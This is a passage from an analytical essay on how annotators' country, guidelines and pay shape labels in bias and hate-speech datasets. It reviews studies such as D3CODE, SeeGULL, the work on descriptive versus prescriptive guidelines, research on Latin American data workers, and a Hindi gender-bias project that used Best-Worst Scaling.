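Each participant rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from each region rated every comment. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, but ratings differed between regions with or without it. Participants also answered a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They judged how well 36 statements described them, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard".

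*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analyses these ratings. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, was highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). It was lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and what the team calls the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences remained after adjusting for age, gender or social status.

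Of the experiments, this one comes closest to showing a North–South divide. Participants in the Arab countries, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, and India and Singapore gave higher ratings than those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania. But participants in China, which is also in the Global South, gave the lowest ratings, averaging below 0.6. Davani and colleagues suspect that this low average may partly reflect an unusual sample, since two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50.

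Average ratings show how easily people take offence, but a dataset builder also needs to know whether they take offence at the same comments. The table gives two agreement scores for each region, both on a scale like kappa's. The last column gives the average share of comments that participants said they did not understand.

| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | "I do not understand" |
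|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 2% |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 6% |
| India and Singapore | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4% |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2% |

In most regions, annotators agreed slightly more with one another than with annotators from other regions, but agreement was low in both cases. Two Nigerians or Ghanaians would often rate the same comment differently, and replacing one of them with a Canadian would make only a little difference.

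Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups, and bias datasets consist largely of such text. But the regions did not split into North and South on any of the three highly disputed comments that Davani and colleagues print. One blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes in sport. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Sinosphere, and India and Singapore did not.

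The last column of the table shows that people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand 6% of the comments, about twice the share in most other regions, although many of them were reading their first language. Canadians probably did not find English comments harder to follow than Egyptians did. Perhaps people who work in a second language are more reluctant to admit confusion, or do not notice that they have missed something. Recruitment may also affect the results. The Americans in CREHate, who came from Mechanical Turk, chose "I don't know" for under 3% of their labels, less often than any other panel. Whatever the reason, dataset builders cannot rely on annotators to report the posts they have misread.

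Davani and colleagues found that Care and Purity scores accounted for part of the difference between regions. The 2024 version of *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* concludes that moral values play a "far more important role" than geography. This seems too strong, because in the 2023 analysis, people who scored one point higher on Care than their country's average gave ratings only 0.14 points higher, compared with a gap of 0.39 points between the Arab countries and Oceania. Individuals differ a great deal, but their scores on this questionnaire explain only a little of the variation.

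### Stereotypes known at home and abroad

Whether a stereotype exists is partly a factual question about a society, so annotators' location might matter more for labelling stereotypes than for labelling offensiveness. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) tested this with English pairs of a nationality and a trait, such as "Italian, gangsters". Language models produced about 81,000 candidates, covering countries worldwide as well as Indian and American states. For the comparison by country, the team selected the 1,000 most distinctive candidates for each of eight world regions.

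Three annotators living in the region judged each pair. They said whether the stereotype existed in society, regardless of their own beliefs. For every region except North America, the team then asked three more people who identified with the region but lived in the US. The experiment therefore compares residents with diaspora members and includes no group of complete outsiders. It is relevant to the hardest case for the warning about outsourcing, such as a Hindi speaker in Toronto who labels text from Lucknow.

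Jha and colleagues counted a stereotype as present when at least two of three annotators recognised it. At least 10% of the stereotypes met this threshold only among annotators in the US, and at least 10% met it both there and in the stereotyped group's own region. Others met it only in that region. All three annotators in the US recognised the claim that Indians smell bad, but none in the region did. Two annotators in the region recognised the claim that Japanese people are greedy, but none in the US did.

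Some of these differences make sense because the annotators know different societies. Indians who live in the US hear what Americans say about them, while people in Delhi are more likely to know what Indians say about Biharis. A dataset meant to test whether a chatbot repeats stereotypes common in India therefore needs annotators who know what people in India say now.

The numbers are weaker evidence than the examples, because panels of three often disagree by chance. Suppose 70% of people in a town know a certain stereotype. A panel of three would confirm it by majority vote 78% of the time, so two panels from that town would disagree about a third of the time (2 × 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 0.34). Unlike Lee and colleagues, Jha and colleagues did not compare their results with those of randomly mixed panels, so we cannot tell how much of the difference is due to location.

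The annotators "in the region" were not always local either. Of the project's 89 annotators in 16 countries, only three lived in sub-Saharan Africa, all of them in Kenya. They supplied the regional view of stereotypes about Nigerians, who live on the other side of the continent. Everyone who judged Nepalese and Sri Lankan stereotypes from within South Asia lived in India. None of these annotators in India thought that people stereotype Sri Lankans as good at cricket, but all three in the US did. It is unclear which group an annotator in Sri Lanka would have agreed with.

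### Countries and individuals

In all these experiments, people from the same country often disagreed. Davani and colleagues estimated that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in the D3CODE ratings, while country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18,125 ratings by crowdworkers in 50 countries and also found highly significant differences between countries, but larger ones between individuals.

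These two findings may seem to conflict, but a small example shows how both can be true. Suppose five people in each of two countries read the same 100 posts and mark the hateful ones:

| | Posts that each annotator marks as hateful | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 |
| Country B | 26, 36, 46, 56, 66 | 46 |

Annotators in country B mark six more posts on average, while two people in the same country can differ by as many as 40. With only five people in each country, the six-post gap could easily be luck. But if 1,000 people in each country showed the same spread, the standard deviation within each country would be about 14 posts, and the standard error of the gap would be

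14.1 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.63 posts

The gap would then be more than nine times its standard error, which is very strong evidence that the countries differ. But country would explain only about 4% of the variation between people. If we picked one person at random from each country, the person from country A would still be stricter 40% of the time.

How much country matters to dataset builders depends on how many annotators they hire. If they average the judgements of three people from each country, country B's panel will be stricter about two times in three. With 25 people from each, it will be stricter more than nine times in ten, because individual quirks cancel out. Most bias datasets have about three annotators per post, so their labels may depend more on which three people the team happened to find than on the country they came from, and hiring three local people does not solve this problem.

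Group averages are also a poor guide to how any one person will label a text, and assuming otherwise is known as the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict how individual annotators would label toxic comments, and found that adding information about the annotators' demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. Cai and Zafarani had slightly more success with the CREHate annotators. Their model predicted 77.4% of individual labels correctly with a combination of country, religion, gender and other characteristics, and 76.2% without it.

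In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four English datasets with a statistical method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. In one of them, POPQUORN, 262 people had rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments. No annotator characteristic had a clear effect of its own once the model allowed for each person's general strictness. The POPQUORN data include annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, politics, occupation and education but not their country, so this result is not evidence against an effect of country.

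Maurer and colleagues also reanalysed D3CODE, which records each annotator's country. They split the annotators into two halves and found that those with high Care scores gave higher ratings in both. Country had no clear effect by itself, but it did in combination with other characteristics. Egyptians' ratings, for instance, depended on age and social status in a way that ratings from other countries did not. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, even though everyone had rated the same comments under the same instructions.

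Annotators' beliefs can also affect their labels in opposite directions for different kinds of text. Maurer and colleagues describe *Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which more conservative American annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated text in African American English as more toxic. Averaging all their ratings could cancel out these tendencies and hide the influence of politics.

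The same could be true of country. The 2.9% figure for D3CODE mainly measures whether people in some countries give higher ratings overall. Annotators in Kano and Lagos could be equally strict on average and still disagree about every tweet that contains *aboki*. Country could therefore have little effect on average ratings but a large effect on the few posts that depend on local vocabulary, where the warning about outsourcing is most plausible.

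### The untested direction

All three experiments used English text, so, like Santy and colleagues' study, they do not test the situation the warning describes. About 59% of the D3CODE participants live in the Global South by UNCTAD's classification, but they judged English comments. The disputed examples that Davani and colleagues print include references to Americans and to supporters of Donald Trump.

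Differences might well be larger when someone in the Global North labels Hindi or Hausa text. A Nigerian who reads English fluently has probably seen a lot of American writing online, but few Americans have read much Hausa. Davani and colleagues also point out that English comments probably contain little of the abuse specific to other regions and languages. But a team that needs labels for Hausa tweets has to hire people who read Hausa, most of whom are locals or emigrants. The realistic comparison is so often between residents and emigrants, and SeeGULL is the only one of the three experiments that comes close to it.

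Translation lets people label text in a language they can't read, but it may change what they are judging. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) describes a project in which three native speakers each of English, Urdu and Spanish labelled tweets. Bilingual experts also translated 510 tweets into English so that all three groups could label them. During training, the annotators discussed insults such as the Urdu word for "dog". An English speaker who sees only "dog" may not realise how insulting the original is. Disagreements between the groups could therefore come from the translation as well as from the annotators' backgrounds.

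Local standards can also differ within one country. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate speech tests for South-east Asian languages, used Indonesian annotators from two cities. They disagreed about whether some sentences sounded natural, because the word *dan* ("and") seems too formal in Jakarta but not in Surabaya. This is a minor difference in style, but slurs can also vary between cities, as *aboki* does in Nigeria.

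*GENDIS* (2026) has 3,200 YouTube comments about gender from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three annotators who knew the country labelled each comment. *GENDIS* acknowledges that such small panels cannot fully represent their countries. Each panel labelled only its own country's comments, so a difference between the Kenyan and Nigerian labels could come from the comments, the countries or the few people on each panel.

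To test the warning directly, researchers would give the same Hausa tweets and guidelines to residents of Kano, Hausa speakers who have lived in Europe for years, and Europeans who learned Hausa as adults. Each group would need well over three people, and the researchers would have to compare these groups with randomly mixed groups, as Lee and colleagues did. They would also need to report results for tweets with local slang separately, because an overall average could hide the group differences on those tweets, which matter most.

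## Guidelines and working conditions: who decides what counts as biased

The experiments that compare countries used the same instructions for all annotators, so they can't test the second premise, that guidelines carry their writers' assumptions. Testing it requires giving similar people different instructions, which several teams have done with English text. Other researchers have studied commercial labelling workplaces to find out who writes the instructions and what happens when annotators disagree with them.

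### How instructions change the answers

Guidelines usually include examples, and people tend to copy them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 English datasets of test items, mostly questions, written by crowdworkers. For each dataset, they found the most common wording in the instructions' examples and counted how often the workers used it. On average, this wording appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the workers' items. In a dataset about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although "What is the duration of" would have worked too.

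To check whether most people would write "how long" anyway, the team asked graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples. The students used the usual wording in 68% of duration questions with examples and 38% without. In the other dataset, whose examples favoured "What is the name", the shares were 32% and 8%. Only ten students took part, but the differences are large.

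These people were writing text, whereas annotators of a bias dataset choose labels, so the percentages don't apply to them. Annotators might still have the same habit. If every example of hate speech in a guideline concerns race, they may start looking for race and overlook an insult about caste.

Instructions can also give annotators knowledge they lack. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of English tweets. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). Some phrases that are friendly among speakers of the dialect look rude to other people.

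The team gave 1,351 of these tweets to new workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw a statistical model's estimate of the tweet's dialect and read that dialect can indicate the author's race. The team told a third group to consider the author's likely race. Five people in each group rated each tweet. The table shows their answers for tweets in African American English.

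| What annotators saw | "Yes", offensive to anyone | "Yes", offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered annotators' ratings of how offensive the material would be to anyone, but only the information about race significantly lowered their ratings of how offensive it was to them personally. All the groups came from the same pool of workers, about three quarters of them white, so the instructions probably caused the change. This is encouraging for dataset builders who have to rely on outsiders, because a little context noticeably changed the ratings.

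However, Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Annotators with that motive might excuse a hostile tweet as readily as a friendly one, and the team did not compare the new ratings with those of dialect speakers. Whoever wrote the instructions also had to know beforehand that dialect was the problem. Similarly, guideline writers can warn annotators about *aboki* only if they already know both of its meanings.

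Giving annotators a short definition seems to have much less effect. The definition of extremely offensive language in the D3CODE experiment was "profanity, strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" used to insult a person or group. Davani and colleagues measured the differences between regions with an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. It was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, so the definition brought the regions only slightly closer together.

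### Guidelines that invite opinions and guidelines that impose one

More detailed guidelines can have a much larger effect. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call guidelines "descriptive" if they ask for annotators' own views, and "prescriptive" if they tell annotators to apply one particular view. To show the difference, the team recruited 60 people in the UK and divided them into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, and the team chose these tweets because three earlier annotators had split two to one on each.

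| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| One-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who read the one-sentence definition disagreed as much as those who gave their personal opinions, which is consistent with the D3CODE result. The detailed criteria removed most of the disagreement. This is the most direct evidence for the second premise, because it suggests that whoever writes a detailed guideline largely decides the labels.

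Since all the annotators lived in the UK, the experiment cannot show whether 20 Kenyans would have applied the criteria the same way. If they would have, the annotators' country would hardly matter for a dataset with detailed rules, though the labels could depend a great deal on the country of whoever wrote the rules.

Röttger and colleagues think both styles of guidelines are useful. Descriptive guidelines turn annotation into a kind of opinion survey that can show which posts divide people and preserve the views of minorities. But a representative survey needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post, and researchers cannot easily distinguish sincere disagreement from carelessness. Keeping only the majority label also discards the disagreement that the survey was meant to record.

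Prescriptive guidelines suit a company that has to enforce a written policy. When annotators disagree, the company knows that someone has made a mistake or that a rule is unclear, and can correct it. The rules are also written down, so other people can read and challenge them. But whoever chooses which view to impose may ignore marginalised groups, and annotators must still use their own judgement where the rules have gaps.

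Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing one style deliberately, but dataset builders often mix styles. Only five of the 11 English abusive-language datasets the team reviewed followed one style closely. The labels in the other six therefore reflect some mixture of the builders' views and the annotators'.

Local annotators can contribute most when the guidelines require their judgement. If a team hires people in Kano because they know Hausa insults, then gives them a closed list of insults to look for, it makes little use of what they know.

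### Northern clients and Southern workers

Commercial labelling is mostly prescriptive, and the rules usually come from the Global North. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in the theoretical paper *Discipline and Label* that companies regard annotation as unskilled and send it to countries where labour is cheap. The researchers believe most annotators live in the Global South, although reliable figures are scarce because companies keep them secret. These workers are given Western social categories in their instructions, and the models trained on their labels bring those categories back to the West.

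Venezuela is a well-studied example. According to *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), online data work was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelan workers in its sample. Their clients were mostly in the United States, followed by Europe, and some workers started very early to match the clients' office hours. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) adds that weak institutions allow foreign platforms to set and enforce their own rules.

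Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied the instructions given to workers at three online platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. They collected 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. One task asked workers to sort faces into "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous". Many of the Latin American workers thought these categories made no sense. Another set of instructions used "foreign language" to mean any language except English.

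Many of the hate speech tasks used the groups that US law protects, which leaves out categories such as economic class. Gonzalo, a worker on one of the Venezuelan platforms, told the researchers that a Latino would read a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but a client would not, and would mark a worker who labelled it hateful as wrong. Gonzalo was in the Global South and belonged to the group under attack, but the label still followed the client's view.

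The clients' rules could also be wrong by any country's standards. One client asked workers whether images were racist but told them not to count as racist a type of content that included a cartoon about burning Jews in an oven.

Workers had few ways to object. Those on the platforms could not send feedback to clients. At the Argentine company, complaints went through managers and rarely reached the client, and management encouraged workers to think about "what the client might want". However, managers and team leaders helped the company's largest client draft its instructions, and in one project the workers themselves invented the labels for vehicles in a video. But the client wanted "neutral" Spanish without local idioms, so the workers spent a lot of time debating which words it would accept.

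Much of this work involved images, and some of it was for American products, for which American categories may have been appropriate. Miceli and Posada recruited many of the workers through online groups and personal contacts, so their experiences may not be typical. The study shows how a client's categories can override a worker's judgement, but not how many labels changed as a result.

### Pay and the client's answer

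Workers have a financial reason to label data the way the client wants. One set of instructions that Miceli and Posada collected warned that "judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". In practice, a response counted as high quality if it matched what the client considered correct.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers about annotation, uses the term "performative alignment" for when workers who fear losing their pay suppress their own cultural understanding and guess "what the requester wants". The review bases this on three earlier papers and does not measure how common this behaviour is.

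Suppose, for example, that a worker is sure a post is hateful but thinks there is a 70% chance that the client disagrees. The task pays five cents only if the worker's answer matches the client's. The worker would earn an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 cents by answering honestly and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 cents by answering "not hateful". If three workers reason like this, they will agree with one another and the dataset will have a high kappa, even though none of them believes the label is correct.

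Poorer workers find it harder to ignore this incentive and argue with a client about a label. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, an excerpt from a book based partly on interviews with 38 data workers, Posada (2026) describes a Venezuelan family who returned from Colombia when both parents lost their livelihoods because of the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on a platform called Hive and earned 18 cents by labelling images of roads. His father joined in and made just over $2 on his first day, and soon the whole family was working. They earned $20 on their best day, in December 2020. By the following summer, they were earning less than the $5 a week needed to withdraw money from Hive.

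Pay is also low in Kenya. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reports from Nairobi that data labellers often earn just a few dollars a day. One of the largest employers there is Sama, a company based in San Francisco that has worked for Meta and OpenAI. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a former annotator, spent eight hours a day labelling pornography and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, also criticises the terms that technology companies impose on data workers.

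Non-disclosure agreements can affect labels as well as working conditions. One advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that outsiders can read and challenge them, but only if they are public. If a Kenyan annotator notices that the guidelines are wrong about a local slur, they may have no way to tell the client, and the agreement may forbid them to tell anyone else.

None of these accounts compares the labels of well-paid and badly paid annotators, so the size of pay's effect on labels is unknown. Better pay alone might not be enough to change them. Röttger and colleagues paid their British annotators at least £16 an hour, and those who received detailed criteria still gave nearly uniform answers. Annotators may follow instructions simply because they think that is their job. Moving annotation to the Global South might therefore leave the labels unchanged if people in the North still write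 the guidelines, even when the annotators know the language well.

### Local annotators with an imported scheme

Local researchers sometimes adopt foreign labelling rules even when no foreign client requires them to. Rifat, Safir and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making*, studied how students at a Bangladeshi university built a dataset about religious violence in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. The students collected more than 168,000 comments, mostly in Bangla, from 200 YouTube videos about violent incidents, and selected 6,046 for labelling. The six annotators were all Bangladeshi, three Hindu and three Muslim.

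The annotators gave each comment a score from 0 to 4:

| Score | Category |
|---|---|
| 0 | Peace or non-violence |
| 1 | Social rights |
| 2 | Justification of violence, or "passive violence" |
| 3 | Re-socialisation, de-socialisation or deportation |
| 4 | Killing or attack |

The project's leaders adapted four of these categories from a 1990 paper on cultural violence by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung. The paper contains little about religious conflict in South Asia. They added "social rights" after using software to find common topics in the comments. The scheme had no label for religion, although the students had used religious keywords to collect the data.

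Annotators interpreted comments such as "May Allah destroy them" in different ways, since a reader could take this as a prayer, a curse or a call for violence. The guidelines did not explain how to label religious language. Annotators searched online for unfamiliar Islamic terms, often on English-language websites unrelated to South Asia.

The leaders had also removed information about the videos to keep the annotators objective, but the annotators sometimes recognised the events anyway. One Hindu annotator realised that a hateful comment referred to a Quran being found at a Hindu place of worship, and felt horrible reading it. A Muslim woman gave a 3 to a comment telling a female journalist to wear a hijab, explaining, "It is my right what dress I would wear or not." Muslim annotators rated some anti-Hindu comments as more violent than other annotators did, perhaps because they were trying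 too hard to be fair, but the final scores do not record any of these reasons.

The annotators disagreed about more than 1,200 comments, about a fifth of the total. Sometimes one chose 1 and another chose 4. The leaders usually settled these disagreements by majority vote. They had not added a category for faith because they did not know how to justify one from Galtung's paper or their computer analysis, and Rifat and colleagues think they were reluctant to depart from academic norms. So the pressure to use a foreign scheme came from what the students expected other researchers to accept.

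Rifat and colleagues recommend treating faith as its own category and drawing on research about violence in South Asia. They did not have anyone relabel the comments this way, so it is unclear whether the annotators would have agreed more often. Religion also does not fit on a scale of violence. The students could instead have recorded the target of each comment separately, as the builders of the African hate speech datasets did. Advice from Hindu and Muslim scholars might have helped with unfamiliar phrases, though the scholars could have had their own biases.

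### The case for shared rules

Researchers who want to compare countries or languages need guidelines with at least some common definitions. If Kenyan annotators labelled 12% of posts as hateful under Kenyan rules and Indian annotators labelled 6% under Indian rules, researchers could not tell whether Kenyans post more hatred or define it more broadly.

Social media companies need consistent rules. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation systems, and Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of such guidelines in 2021. Without common rules, a company might delete an insult in Lagos and leave the same one up in Accra. Common rules can also protect minorities in places where local annotators share the prejudice against them.

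There are strong arguments for shared rules, but people in the Global North don't have to be the ones who write them. Annotators everywhere could apply the same principle, such as a ban on attacking people because of the group they belong to, while residents of each country supply the relevant groups, slurs and exceptions. Annotators in India would then look for abuse about caste, which they might miss if they used only an American list of protected groups. Residents may still disagree about which groups need protection.

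### Letting annotators change the rules

Some researchers have tried writing the guidelines with annotators. *Reimagining Data Work* reports on a project about news coverage of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries, including journalists, activists and researchers, took part between December 2024 and October 2025. The organisers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices in English and translated it into Spanish and Portuguese. Participants then used the list to label news articles in small groups and discussed what it had missed.

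The organisers added images to the task because participants pointed out that a photograph can also frame a story in a harmful way. They also added a category for the use of the passive voice to excuse a killer, which is common in Spanish-language news. Participants in the English workshop stressed culturally specific terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death", while those in the Spanish workshop emphasised legal definitions of feminicide in Latin America.

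The participants also found a problem with the translation. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish, participants understood this as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. An annotator working alone with the translated list might never have had a chance to point this out.

Participants disagreed, for example, about whether reports should give the exact location of a crime, partly because countries document crimes differently. The organisers responded by holding separate workshops in Spanish and English and grouping people by region where they could. This made it easier to discuss local practices but made a single set of rules for all the articles less likely. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and they favour resolving it through discussion among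 local experts. The feminicide workshops suggest that discussion can improve a guideline even when participants still disagree.

The project was not a controlled experiment, so it is hard to say how much the new categories changed the labels. Most participants also came from existing networks of activists and journalists, whose views on reporting may differ from the general public's.

Workshops are also slow and fairly expensive. The organisers paid participants $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, and paid those who helped run the discussions $100. Afterwards, 28 people labelled an average of 15.5 articles each on their own for additional pay, producing about 430 annotations in total. The Hausa dataset alone needed nearly 20,000 labels. For a dataset of that size, it would probably make more sense to hold workshops to write and test the guidelines, then pay a larger group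 of local annotators to apply them and report any rules that don't work.

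## The Hindi gender-bias study: local women as annotators

The feminicide workshops relied on journalists, activists and researchers, who knew the subject well. Hada and colleagues tried to involve women with much less schooling in *Akal Badi ya Bias*, the study behind the warning about outsourcing. They first searched for sexist Hindi sentences using methods made for English and Chinese, and found few. They then asked 14 young women in Lucknow, in the northern Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, what gender bias meant to them. They also paid 15 low-income women in Kannauj, a rural district of the same state, to rank sentences by how biased they were, but these women's answers were close to random.

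### Searching for biased sentences

In one method, Hada and colleagues looked for Hindi sentences that resembled sexist English ones. They started with 10 million Hindi sentences, mostly from news articles, magazines and blogs. The language model LaBSE converted each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they are in different languages.

In an earlier study, *Fifty Shades of Bias* (Hada, Seth and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked 1,000 machine-written English sentences by gender bias. The team also converted the 100 highest-scoring sentences into numbers. For each one, a program found the five Hindi sentences with the most similar numbers, which made 500 candidates. Two of the researchers then read 100 candidates each and judged about 20% of them biased.

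This seems low, given that the search started from openly sexist sentences and covered 10 million others. Hada and colleagues suspect that news websites had already edited out most of the prejudice. The method also finds sentences about the same subject whether or not they are sexist, so a search based on "Women can't drive" might return a report about a new licence rule for women.

The other methods gave mixed results:

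| Method | Text | Sentences checked | Judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | Hindi news and blogs | 200 | 20% |
| Translation into Hindi | English sentences labelled as stereotypes | 100 | 24% |
| Translation into Hindi | Chinese sentences labelled as biased | 100 | 33% |
| Classifier trained on Chinese | YouTube comments | 100 | 36% |
| Scorer trained on English | YouTube comments | 100 | 21% |
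| Adjective search, first model | Hindi tweets and short sentences | 200 | 3% |
| Adjective search, second model | Hindi tweets and short sentences | 200 | 0% |

The adjective search, which came from the Chinese project, did worst. The team used a language model to measure whether each of 684 Hindi adjectives was closer to the word for "woman" or "man", then collected sentences containing the adjectives closest to "woman". Almost none of these sentences were sexist.

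Translation often made sentences too formal. For example, "teacher" became *adhyapak*, although people speaking everyday Hindi often just say "teacher". The 24% for English may also partly reflect the original dataset, which consisted of sentences selected automatically because a pronoun matched the stereotype for a job. "The nurse finished her shift" could qualify, though many readers would see no bias in that sentence in any language.

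The classifier flagged 343 of 7,340 comments on Indian controversies, such as a dispute over banning the hijab. One of the researchers checked 100 of these and found 36 biased. The study gives no figure for randomly chosen comments, so we cannot tell how many biased comments the classifier missed or how much better it did than chance. Most of the comments were in English, so this was only partly a test on Hindi.

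The results show that these methods waste a lot of effort, but not which works best. With only 100 sentences in each sample, the difference between 24% and 33% could easily be chance. Most samples also had only one judge. The judges were research team members from India with native proficiency in Hindi and English and at least an undergraduate degree. People in Kannauj might have judged some of the sentences differently.

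A later paper on Bengali should not count as a replication, although it appears to confirm the findings. Reaj, Das Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali*, report collecting 7,340 YouTube comments, of which a classifier flagged 343, and give the same yields as the Hindi study (24%, 33%, 36% and 21%). Two separate studies in different languages would hardly produce so many identical figures. The paper's own table gives different yields for the same methods (27%, 31%, 38% and 19%), and the paper does not cite the Hindi study.

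Hada and colleagues had the most success with sentences written by GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model used in the 2023 study. It generated 1,800 English sentences, and six of the researchers rejected only about 8% as nonsensical in an Indian context. They did not label the other 92% or so as biased or unbiased, so that figure can't be compared with the yields in the table. The sentences were simple and repetitive, and captured little of Indian culture.

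### The workshop in Lucknow

Because the searches had found so little, Hada and colleagues asked women to supply examples. The Milaan Foundation, an Indian charity that works on women's empowerment, helped run a workshop with 14 women aged 18 to 24. Hindi has no exact equivalent of "bias", so the organisers hoped the women would agree on a definition of gender bias that made sense in their own language and community.

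In one exercise, the women made up stories about two frogs. They tended to describe the female frog as afraid, weak or unsure, and the male frog as brave or curious. They agreed less about the male frog, whom some called stupid or "concerned only about seeming courageous". The exercise revealed stereotypes that the women might not have mentioned if the organisers had asked for a list.

When the women performed short plays in pairs, about three quarters of the pairs showed men and women as equals. Those who portrayed traditional roles warned the audience that this was how their parents or neighbours would behave. The women may have believed in equality, but they also knew what a charity for women's empowerment would want to see. Most were studying for a bachelor's degree, and they had attended the foundation's activities before, so they were not typical of women in Uttar Pradesh.

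The workshop produced more than 80 sentences expressing gender bias, but no clear shared definition of it. By the time the group tried to write one, the women were tired. They had also begun the day confident that they understood gender bias, but many treated sex and gender as the same thing. The organisers saw this as a misunderstanding to correct, which partly conflicts with the aim of learning the community's own definition.

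Fourteen people wrote 80 sentences, about six each, in their own Hindi and about their own lives. This suggests that local women can supply material that the automatic searches miss. It doesn't show that they would agree on how to label it, because Hada and colleagues did not have anyone rate these sentences. The trial in Kannauj used a different set, which GPT-3.5 had written in English.

### Best-Worst Scaling

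To rank these sentences, Hada and colleagues used Best-Worst Scaling, a method in which people compare several items at once instead of giving each one a score. Annotators often use rating scales differently: one may call a sentence "slightly biased" and another "very biased", even if both think it is worse than the next one. Comparing sentences avoids this problem. Suppose an annotator sees this set:

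- A: Women are too emotional to run a company.
- B: The nurse told her patient to rest.
- C: The men quarrelled, so the climb failed.
- D: The train arrived late.

The annotator chooses A as the most biased and D as the least. These two choices settle five of the six comparisons: A is more biased than B, C and D, and B and C are more biased than D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown, and other sets can help to settle it. Each sentence appears in eight sets, alongside different sentences each time.

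A sentence's score is the share of times that annotators choose it as most biased, minus the share of times they choose it as least biased. If A receives 16 judgements and is the most biased in 12 and the least in one, its score is

12/16 − 1/16 ≈ 0.69

The scores run from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts them to a scale from 0 to 1, where A's score is about 0.84.

The method depends on annotators understanding that "most" and "least" are separate questions. Someone who chooses A for both has said that A is both more and less biased than B, so the researchers learn nothing from the answer.

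### The trial in Kannauj

The 15 women in Kannauj did the task on a smartphone app made by Karya, an Indian company that provides paid digital work to low-income people. Almost all of them belonged to marginalised castes. Two thirds had household incomes below 12,000 rupees (about $144) a month, and a third had not passed the tenth grade. When they had work, it was mostly on farms or in other people's homes.

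GPT-3.5 wrote 2,000 English sentences for the trial. The team tried machine translation first, but the results were poor, so people translated the sentences into Hindi. Each woman attended a two-hour online training session and received 261 sets of four sentences. Doing the task properly required reading more than a thousand sentences, many of them more than once.

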